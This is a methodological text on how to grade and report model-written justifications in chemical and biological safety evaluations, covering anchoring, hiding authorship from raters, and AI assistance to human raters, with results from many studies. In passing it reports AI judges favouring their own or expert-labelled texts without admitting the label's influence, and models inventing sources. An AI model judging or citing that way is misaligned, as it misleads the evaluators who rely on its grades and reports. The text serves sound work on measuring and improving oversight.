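STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers to describe the scoring method and how they created the grading criteria. It also asks for an example item with a response, measures of uncertainty, the number of runs and the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. To let someone else reproduce a score for justifications, a report should add:

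- the list of claims, with the decisive ones marked before grading
- the rule for deciding which claims a citation covers
- the treatment of partial support, uncited claims and undecided citations
- the unit of averaging (citations, claims or whole justifications)
- any weights and penalties, and whether the evaluator fixed them before seeing the results
- the numbers behind every percentage, including each type of citation fault
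- how the evaluator chose the citations, if raters checked only a sample
- the judge's exact version, instructions and measured error rates
- the unit and number of resamples, and the random seed (the number that lets software repeat the same draws)

The report should also say where the criteria came from, because their source can affect scores. For ScholarQA-CS2, Bragg and colleagues built the list of necessary points from the answers of ten systems, including those they were testing. When they tried leaving out one system's answers at a time, for five systems, three of the five lost an average of 2.5 points on coverage. A new system that contributed nothing to the list could be at a similar disadvantage.

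Some justifications contain information that would help someone cause harm, so the evaluator can't publish them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from it in the report. The evaluator could still publish the label for each claim and citation without the text, so readers who prefer a different formula could calculate their own score.

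## Preventing anchoring on verdicts and scores

Publishing every label doesn't help much if an earlier verdict influenced some of them. Psychologists call this anchoring. A rater who has just read that a model judge scored the fever-medicine justification 9 out of 10 may open source E expecting to find a dose limit, and accept a vague passage they would otherwise have rejected.

### Four anchors

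Every rater sees the justification's own conclusion. Knowing that the text concludes "the dose is safe" tells a rater what each source should contain, which makes it easier to read support into an ambiguous sentence. Raters can also judge the justification's claims too harshly if they think its conclusion is wrong.

A model judge's score gives the rater a number to start from, and people tend to stay too close to such a number. Jin and colleagues' judge, for example, scored conversations about 24 points higher than experts who couldn't see its scores. If the experts had seen those scores and moved a quarter of the way towards them, the gap would have shrunk to about 18 points, and the judge would have looked more accurate than it was.

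If one rater sees another's score before grading, their opinions can look independent when they aren't. In their study of AI peer reviewers, Kim and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which two committees independently reviewed about 10% of the submissions to the NeurIPS conference. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If the second committee had known the first one's decisions, the two would probably have agreed more often, but the organisers would have learned less about how arbitrary the decisions were.

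A rater's judgement of one item can shift their judgement of the next in either direction. After nine good citations, a rater may expect the tenth to be good and check it less carefully. After a fabricated citation, a vague but real source may look good by comparison, or the rater may become suspicious and reject it. If every rater reads the claims in the same order, they may all make the same mistake, and measuring their agreement won't reveal it.

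### Correcting a machine's suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied people who check answers that they believe come from an AI. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value for a certain year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and the participant marked that value as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong.

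They randomly varied three things:

- whether participants who marked a value as incorrect also had to enter the right one
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus of £0.75

The results come from the other seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Participants who had to enter the right value marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent. The extra work therefore affected the kind of mistakes people made more than the number.

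Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table separately. Participants who didn't notice the early errors also had no reason to lose trust in the AI. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out an effect of first impressions. The researchers cite a 2021 experiment in which people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

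Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views corrected fewer suggestions, accepted more wrong ones and were less accurate. This is a correlation, so something else about them could explain it. Sceptics also rejected more right suggestions, so hiring only sceptics would create a different bias. Beck and colleagues recommend a diverse group of raters instead.

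The type of error mattered even more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counted. A misattributed citation to a relevant source is probably closer to this last type, because the source looks right until the rater works out what it covers.

Everyone in the experiment saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how far the suggestions moved people from the answers they would have given alone. The researchers also couldn't study the effect of table order, because the software didn't record it. Some of them had found in 2024 that the order of items changes people's labels, so an evaluator who shuffles claims should save the order each rater saw.

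### Recording a judgement before seeing advice

An obvious protection is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, included this among three designs meant to make people think before accepting advice. Another design made people wait 30 seconds for the advice, and the third made them click a button to request it.

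The 199 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how participants did on the first choice.

| | No advice | Advice shown at once | Three think-first designs |
|---|---|---|---|
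| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the think-first designs more than tripled the share of correct choices compared with showing its advice immediately. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference measured in standard deviations) was 0.66 for correct choices and 0.36 for following the AI less. Across all questions, d was only 0.03. People who never saw the wrong advice still did much better than those who thought first and then saw it.

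The effect sizes combine the three designs, so none of them measures the effect of deciding first alone. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the designs. Participants rated the think-first systems as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They also trusted and liked these systems slightly less, but those differences could have been due to chance.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of having specialists decide before they see an AI's assessment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with each image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change. The rows marked with an asterisk cover only the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

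| | AI shown at once | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| AI-flagged findings that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy overall | 91% | 90% |
| Agreement among radiologists (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Deciding before seeing the AI's output made radiologists less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. With so few participants, the differences in accuracy are uncertain. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance among more than two raters, was higher in the group that saw the AI first. Evaluators who treat agreement as a sign of quality could therefore mistake a shared anchor for good grading.

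Better evidence of anchoring comes from the red triangle that the software put beside a finding if the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately reported 20% of the findings just below this threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who decided before seeing the output, the figures were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the larger jump in the first group was probably due to the triangle.

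The radiologists who decided first took no longer than the other group (both averaged about 190 seconds an image), but they found the AI less useful. They revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and only about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were, so a recorded first judgement can evidently become an anchor too.

Earlier results were mixed. Both papers cite a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. Buçinca and colleagues say it showed that people made better decisions when they judged first. Fogliato and colleagues call the gain marginal and mention a similar experiment of their own, in which they detected no difference.

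Whether raters should see a model judge's score depends on the purpose of the grades. If the grades will serve as reference labels for testing the judge, raters should never see its score. If the aim is the most accurate final grade and the judge is known to be good, raters can see its score after recording their own.

### Staged unblinding in a business benchmark

Raters can also see the automatic results in stages. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used this approach to check the automatic grading of long answers to business-school case questions. Three people with experience of grading such work followed seven steps:

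1. Read the question and the instructor's reference solution, and decide whether both are usable.
2. Write a rubric of at least three criteria, without seeing the model's answer.
3. Read the answer and mark each criterion as met or not met.
4. Look at the automatic rubric and rate it as acceptable, mainly acceptable or unacceptable.
5. Look at the model judge's score and reasons, and rate them on the same scale.
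6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two scores and say which is better, or that they are equivalent.

The published results cover ten answers that all three raters graded. The scores from step 3 had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the judge's, and the judge was 6.4 percentage points more lenient on average. A human score was within ten points of the judge's 40% of the time, while two human scores were within ten points of each other 46.7% of the time. In the later steps, the raters found all the automatic rubrics and 96% of the judge's scores at least mainly acceptable. They preferred the judge's score to their own, or called the two equivalent, 74% of the time.

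The results from step 3 are better evidence of how well the judge grades, because the raters hadn't yet seen its work. By step 5, they had read its reasons, and some may have deferred to it, as Hwang's near-experts may have done. On the one answer where a rater called the judge's score unacceptable, the human scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Raters may also accept almost any reasonable score once they learn how subjective the grading is.

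The reference solution stayed visible throughout, and the automatic rubric was based on it too. Agreement between the human and automatic grades therefore can't show whether either grading method would catch a mistake in the solution.

Patel and colleagues didn't test the staging, because every rater followed the same steps. An evaluator could test it by showing the automatic rubric and score to some randomly chosen raters before they grade, and measuring how far their grades move towards that score. The evaluator could also plant errors in the answers to check whether staging makes the grades more accurate.

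### When the text gives away the conclusion

Software can hide a judge's score until the rater has finished, but the conclusion is harder to hide because it is part of the justification. Deleting the last sentence often isn't enough. In the fever-medicine example, claim 5 is that the recommended dose is within the limit for the child's weight, which almost reveals the verdict.

One solution is to have the rater answer the question before reading the justification. A pharmacist could first read the parent's question, the child's weight and the chatbot's reply, and record whether the dose is safe. This works only if the rater knows enough to answer, and answering a hard question could take longer than grading the justification. The form should include a "can't tell" option, since a rater who has to guess may later defend the guess.

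Raters can instead check the claims without seeing the conclusion. Someone else splits the justification into claims, marks the decisive ones and removes the verdict. Software then shows the rater one claim at a time with its source. The decisive claims should still come before the rest, but the order within each group should be randomized separately for each rater. The previous claim can still influence a label, but shuffling makes raters less likely to share the same bias, so averaging or comparing their labels becomes more useful.

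For decisive claims, the evaluator can also hide the claim and ask a neutral question, such as "What is the largest single dose that source E gives for a 20 kg child?" If the source gives no such dose, the rater writes "none given" before learning that the justification relies on a dose limit. Without a figure to look for, the rater is less likely to accept a passage that only resembles the claim.

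The form should require similar effort for every label. If "no support" requires a written explanation and "full support" takes one click, raters may accept more bad citations. Beck's participants accepted more wrong values when rejecting them took extra work. Requiring the closest passage or a record of the search with either label would reduce that temptation. As another remedy, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another correct them.

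### Two recorded passes

The main objection to checking claims separately is that they can lose their context, even after careful rewriting. Shuffling them also hides what their order implies, as in Zheng's example of the outing that seemed to provoke the violence.

These are good reasons to read the whole text, but the rater can do that after checking the claims and keep both sets of labels.

| Stage | What the rater sees | What the rater records |
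|---|---|---|
| Before the justification | The question and the reply under review | An answer, or "can't tell" |
| First pass | Single claims and their sources, in random order | A support label and the closest passage |
| Second pass | The whole justification | Final labels, implied claims and a verdict on the reasoning |
| Afterwards | Other raters' verdicts and, if needed, the judge's score | Whether to keep or change the verdict, and why |

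The evaluator should calculate the score from the second-pass labels, which take the context into account, and report agreement for both passes. If a rater changes 12 of 100 labels on the second pass, 11 of them in the justification's favour, the context may have supplied missing information, or the conclusion may have made the rater more lenient. A third person can tell which by checking whether the surrounding text contains what the claim lacked. Raters should give a brief reason for every decisive label in the second pass, including those they keep, so that changing a label doesn't take more work than keeping it.

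Deciding first didn't slow the radiologists down, but a long justification takes more rereading than an X-ray, so two passes will probably take longer than one. An evaluator with little time could make both passes over the decisive claims and read the rest once. The experiments on advice support recording a judgement early, but they didn't test this procedure on justifications, so evaluators should run a small trial with planted errors before any large evaluation.

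## Telling raters who wrote the text

A line at the top of the page naming the author can influence even a rater who hasn't seen anyone else's verdict. The fever-medicine justification might seem more convincing under "Written by a pharmacist" than under "Written by an AI model". A disclosure effect is the change in a rating caused by telling the rater who or what wrote the text.

The experiments in this section used news summaries, blog posts, literary exercises and similar texts rather than justifications from safety evaluations, so applying their results to safety evaluations takes some guesswork.

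### The same texts under three labels

AI and human texts may differ in quality, so comparing the ratings of texts labelled "AI" and "human" doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Researchers therefore show the same pairs of texts, one by an AI and one by a human, to three randomly assigned groups. One group sees no labels, one sees correct labels, and one sees swapped labels. If raters respond only to the texts, all three groups will choose the AI text equally often. The difference between the swapped-label and correct-label groups measures how much the labels affect raters' choices.

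*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used this design for three tasks: rephrasing encyclopedia introductions, summarising news and arguing for a position. GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model wrote the AI texts. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 16,200 judgements.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, applied it to literary style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write versions of 30 of them. Then 556 people and 13 models chose the version that better matched each style, giving 2,780 human responses and 3,488 model responses.

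The table shows how often raters chose the AI text.

| Raters and task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift from correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| People, news summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| People, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |
| People, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
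| Models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI text in every task. In Zhu's experiments, they preferred whichever text had the human label. In the literary experiment, people were about evenly split when the labels were correct and shifted clearly towards the AI text when the labels were swapped.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that raters couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart. That fits the results for rephrased and persuasive texts, where about half the guesses were wrong. For summaries, only 43.1% of 1,800 guesses were wrong, so raters did better than chance. The unlabelled group had to guess the author before choosing a text, so its choices may partly reflect those guesses.

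The literary labels contrasted Queneau and his translator with GPT-4, so some people may have deferred to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored" and found a similar shift, but this time they tested only models.

One of the exercises bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people still chose it, compared with 6 of 33 when it was labeled as human-written. The drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the human label helped. Among the models, the human label raised the share choosing GPT-4's version from 11 of 38 to 23 of 36. GPT-4o mini praised the text for leaving out the letter.

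### Model judges and names

The literary experiment suggests that a model judge can be more sensitive to names than people are. The names of particular models matter too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude write blog posts and judge them with no labels, correct labels or one of two sets of false labels.

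The label "Claude" generally raised a post's scores, and the label "Gemini" lowered them. Gemini picked its own posts as the best 45.3% of the time without labels, 11.3% with correct labels and 51.4% when they carried Claude's name. False labels shifted choices of the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but shifted ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12. The study used only ten blog titles, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

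A label can change scores without naming the writer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten LLM judges to rate sets of story ingredients, which contain no prose and so have no writing style. The judges scored the same sets 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when they were labelled "your own selection" than when they were labelled "another language model". Whether the label was true made no significant difference. In a repeat of the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered feasibility scores, so correcting every score by the same amount wouldn't remove the bias.

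The scores more recent models give still vary with the name attached to a text. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score four texts of his own from 0 to 10, changing only the file name. Compared with a neutral name or his first name, a chatbot's name lowered Sol's average score by 0.09 and Argon's by 0.20, and raised Sonnet's by 0.12.

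Some individual texts showed larger effects than these averages. A rival chatbot's name raised Sonnet's score for an essay on chess by 0.77 points compared with a neutral name, but lowered its score for a teaching assignment by 0.11. An evaluator with only one justification to grade therefore can't assume the bias is small just because the average is.

A judge's written reasons don't reliably reveal the problem either, because they read as plausible arguments about the text. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of explanations in which the same model discussed the same two passages, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. The swap changed the model's choice in 32.5% of pairs, and its arguments usually changed too. Several models praised the phonetic spelling in a Cockney version under its human label, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the same version "nearly incomprehensible"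 under an AI label. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, likewise found that judges favoured texts labelled as the work of experts or humans without acknowledging the label's influence.

### Why the effect varies

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan read texts and rated their fictitious authors. The researchers then told them that AI had written or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, and asked them to rate the author again. AI had in fact written all the texts.

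After raters learned that AI had helped write a text, they generally rated its author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and ratings fell further as the stated share of AI work rose. Trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for letters and other social writing. People who knew more about AI were more tolerant. However, raters were judging the author's character, not whether the text was correct, and asking them the same questions right after telling them about the AI may encourage them to change their answers.

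Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, found much weaker effects with scientific abstracts. They paid 297 people to edit abstracts written by humans or GPT-4o, and offered a bonus if reviewers accepted the edited version. Only some of the editors knew the source.

| Abstract | Average edit, source hidden | Average edit, source disclosed | Accepted, source hidden | Accepted, source disclosed |
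|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 310 characters | 248 characters | 73.0% | 73.6% |
| AI-written | 245 characters | 211 characters | 70.6% | 77.3% |

Only the drop in edits to human-written abstracts was statistically significant. Editors found AI abstracts slightly less readable when they knew the source, but that difference was of borderline significance. The reviewers never learned the source, so the acceptance rates show only how disclosure affected the editing. The study is therefore weak evidence about what graders would do if they knew the source, and it doesn't really contradict Nakano's.

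Other experiments measured readers' ratings directly, but their results still disagree. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated advice higher when it was labeled as human-written (3.91 against 3.60). They also rated advice that AI had written higher than advice that humans had written (4.05 against 3.46), so the real source affected ratings about twice as much as the label did. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on ratings of short fiction.

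The type of text probably explains some of the variation. Readers may feel more cheated by an AI-written apology than by an AI-written equipment manual. A justification is closer to the manual, but readers can still object to AI authorship. In Nakano's study, the most common negative comments concerned credibility and expertise, especially for descriptive and exploratory texts. One participant pointed out that nobody could tell whether the author had verified the AI's information.

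Higher stakes could weaken or strengthen the effect of telling raters who wrote a text. The bonus in the abstract study may have kept editors focused on the text, but Haverals and Martin cite research in which people distrusted algorithms more when decisions had serious consequences. The effect also depends on whether raters choose between texts or rate each one. If two texts are almost equally good, a slight bias is enough to change which one a rater picks, but it might barely change a rating. This would fit the gap between choices and ratings in Saraf's results.

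Labels may also matter less when raters can check the answer, as with the banned letter. If so, knowing who wrote a justification should have little effect on whether a rater finds a dose limit in source E, and more on whether the rater finds the reasoning as a whole convincing. Nobody seems to have tested this on justifications.

Some of the suspicion that an AI label creates may be useful, because models do invent sources. But a rater should open the sources for the decisive claims no matter who wrote the text, and an evaluator can require that without naming the author.

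### A protocol for hiding the author

Someone who won't be grading should prepare the texts. The procedure is:

1. Remove the names of the author, model and developer from the text, file name, metadata and links. Keep the names of the cited sources' authors, because raters need them to find the sources.
2. Put every justification in the same layout and citation style without changing its wording.
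3. Mix in human-written justifications that answer the same questions at a similar length. Don't tell raters how many there are.
4. Have raters grade the texts, with other people's verdicts and scores hidden too, and lock their scores.
5. After the last text, ask raters to guess who wrote each one, how sure they are and what gave it away.
6. Reveal the authors. Store any later comments or changes separately from the locked scores.

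Model judges need the first two steps as well, and their instructions shouldn't mention whose work they are grading.

Raters should guess who wrote each text only after they have rated all the texts. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which people rated each of ten poems before guessing whether a human or an AI had written it. That order protects only the first rating, because after the first guess participants knew that the question would return. The consent page had also told them that the study was about authorship.

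The guesses show how well the blinding worked. Suppose half of 40 justifications are human-written and a rater identifies the author type correctly for 28. The 95% interval for that rater's accuracy is about 55% to 82%, so the rater could probably tell some of them apart. The evaluator should publish this result with the scores. Suspicion did not necessarily cause every low score for a text the rater guessed was AI-written, because the rater may have guessed "AI" out of dislike for the text.

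An evaluator can also measure the disclosure effect directly by giving spare justifications to two random groups of raters and telling only one group who really wrote them. This measures what would happen if raters knew the truth and avoids false labels, but it can't separate the effects of the labels as cleanly as a swap can.

### What blinding can't solve

A model's style can still identify it when its name is removed. In a second experiment, Popov gave the same three judges 90 texts written by AI models, without labels. GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts from its own model family 0.34 points higher than a statistical model predicted from the other scores, and Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than predicted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 points lower than predicted. The judges may have recognised the style or had similar preferences to the writer.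 Averaging scores from judges from several model families could reduce the bias but might not remove it.

People may notice style too. In the abstract study, editors with doctorates changed unlabelled AI text more than human text, while less qualified editors changed the human text more. Rewriting every justification in one style, as Chae and colleagues did with their research proposals, would hide more of the clues to who wrote it. But this is too risky when raters have to check exact claims, because the rewriting could drop a qualifier or turn "may" into "should".

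Even changing the layout can affect ratings. The shared format in the ScholarQA-CS2 study may have made Elicit's reports look worse. Popov cites research in which papers typeset in LaTeX, which is common in science, seemed better to readers. An evaluator can have a separate group of raters grade a few justifications in their original layout to see whether the scores change.

Raters may also have a right to know what they are reading. Nakano and colleagues concealed the purpose of their study at first, then explained it after the first ratings and let people leave with full pay, which three of 264 did. With paid raters, it is simpler to say at the start that some texts may come from AI models and that raters won't be told who wrote each text until the scores are final. This may make raters start guessing, but it avoids deceiving them.

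Sometimes the evidence includes the author's identity. If a justification contains the claim "I ran the program and it passed", the rater needs the log to check it, and the log may show the model's name. The evaluator can remove the name from a copy of the log. If that isn't possible, the rater should grade everything else before opening the log.

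## Giving raters machine assistance

Hiding names and verdicts protects raters' judgement, but a rater with a long justification still has dozens of sources to read. A model can help by finding the relevant passages, listing possible faults or labelling the claims itself. The danger is over-reliance, where a rater follows the model's judgement when it is wrong and does worse than they would have alone.

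Most of the experiments on this come from fact-checking and code review, so their application to safety justifications is again an inference.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help for raters. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference label.

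The AI in the study was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and kept the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of remaining runs with that verdict, so if 40 runs remained and 24 had the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 0.60.

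The researchers recruited 475 raters from Prolific without selecting them for skill at fact-checking. Without help, single raters were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for majority votes without explaining the difference.) The AI was right 87.7% of the time.

The AI did much worse when its runs gave different verdicts. Jain and colleagues therefore used a method called routing by confidence, accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and using the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences.

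| Who labelled the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Raters without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The overall gains look small because people labelled only 280 of the 1,918 sentences (15%). Raters without help got about 30 more of those 280 right than the AI did, which is 1.6% of all the sentences.

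Both gains are probably slightly overestimated. The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, and it might work less well on new ones. The raters who saw the quotations could also have practised in earlier rounds, unlike those in the unassisted group.

Routing also can't correct the mistakes that an AI makes confidently. The published figures imply that the AI mislabelled about 236 sentences and that raters never saw about 125 of them. An evaluator who uses routing for a justification should still send a person every decisive claim, along with a random sample of the claims the AI labelled confidently.

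### Quotations or verdicts?

To find out which kind of help worked best, Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments with about 72 different people in each. One group had no help. The other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

- search results alone
- search results and the quotations that the AI had selected as evidence
- one of six combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores
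- a "debate", in which one complete output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. The table compares this help with a fuller version that added the AI's reasoning and verdict. The figures are for single raters.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
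|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% doesn't appear in the paper's text, but it follows from the other figures. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 gives about 69.8. The same calculation reproduces the totals in the other two rows.

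When raters saw only the quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they followed the AI whether it was right or wrong, and the losses where it was wrong cancelled most of the gains. Showing verdicts with confidence scores but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. The effect of showing a verdict alone was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

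The debate and the search results alone had little effect in either direction. The debate contained twice as much text as any other form of help, so raters may have ignored it.

In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the AI was wrong.

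Verdicts could be more useful where the AI is right more often. If raters' accuracy in each column of the table stayed the same, raters would do better with the verdict than with only the quotations once the AI was right on more than about 74% of the sentences. But above about 76%, the AI alone would do better than raters who saw its verdict. The calculation is rough, because easier sentences would change raters' accuracy too, but it suggests that showing single raters a verdict before they decide is seldom the best choice.

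### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions with raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Single raters without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%.

The quotations no longer made a significant difference. On the 280 uncertain sentences, raters who saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those without help. With routing and majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with quotations and 88.9% with the full output.

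Practised raters without help reached 90.3%, halfway from 89.3% to the earlier 91.3%, so practice may account for a good part of the gain that first seemed to come from the quotations. The comparison is only approximate because the groups had different numbers of votes per sentence. Some of the improvement could also have come from weaker raters leaving the pool.

Evaluators who hire specialists therefore shouldn't assume that help designed for beginners will improve the specialists' work. Raters in the study judged single sentences, mainly because reliable reference labels were easier to get for them. A justification's conclusion can depend on several claims, and the study didn't test whether raters could judge the reasoning that connects those claims.

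### Explanations that people follow, and explanations that they check

An earlier experiment found much the same weakness in model-written explanations. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people on Prolific to decide whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

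| What participants saw | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 43% |

The columns refer to ChatGPT's ordinary explanation of each claim, even for participants who didn't see it. Overall accuracy was 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations, but people took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages. An evaluator who measured only average accuracy and speed would choose the explanations and miss how often they misled people.

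Showing people explanations for both answers reduced over-reliance but also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. Adding passages to the explanation didn't significantly improve on the explanation alone. Each group had only 16 people and the model is now old, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

A more recent experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each saw eight claims, with an AI's verdict on each and how certain it was. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could open two documents the AI had used. They then chose between "use AI prediction" and "do more research".

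| Explanation | Used the prediction when it was right | Used the prediction when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, so the explanations didn't measurably raise over-reliance. Several features of the design could explain why the result differs from Si's.

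The control group in Warren's experiment already saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment measures what an explanation adds to a verdict. Si's comparison groups without an explanation saw no verdict. Much of the over-reliance in Si's study could therefore have come from the verdict inside the explanation, and Warren's experiment couldn't detect that effect.

The documents in Warren's study were much easier to check than the sources in Kim's. They opened in the same window, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. Kim's sources were links to other websites, and participants clicked on them far less often. Warren's explanations also quoted the documents, which made it easier to notice when the AI had misread them. The researchers had edited some of the explanations by hand, so explanations straight from a model might be harder to check.

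Participants could also choose "do more research" without deciding whether the claim was true. This is easier than what Si's participants had to do, which was to give the right answer in order to reject a wrong prediction. Raters should have a similar option, and the "cannot tell" label provides one.

Participants still used more than a third of the wrong predictions. Those with an explanation were also less likely to open every document (55% and 57%, compared with 83% in the control group). This did no measurable harm with two short documents, but a rater who skips part of a 90-page guideline may miss the condition that matters. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be very persuasive and may be harder to notice in long documents.

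### Safety tasks and long answers

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test than the DeepMind study, with tasks closer to safety evaluation. Rishub Jain, one of the DeepMind study's two lead authors, worked on both. The later test collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For some items, raters had to decide whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive.

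The majority vote of three unassisted raters was right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The majority vote was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so accuracy would be 78.0% if the correct answer were chosen every time the two disagreed.

The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with short reasons, in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table shows the accuracy of the raters' majority votes.

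| Help | All items, without help | All items, with help | Items the model got wrong, without help | Items the model got wrong, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% | 61.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Partly completed answers from Gemini | 62.5% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

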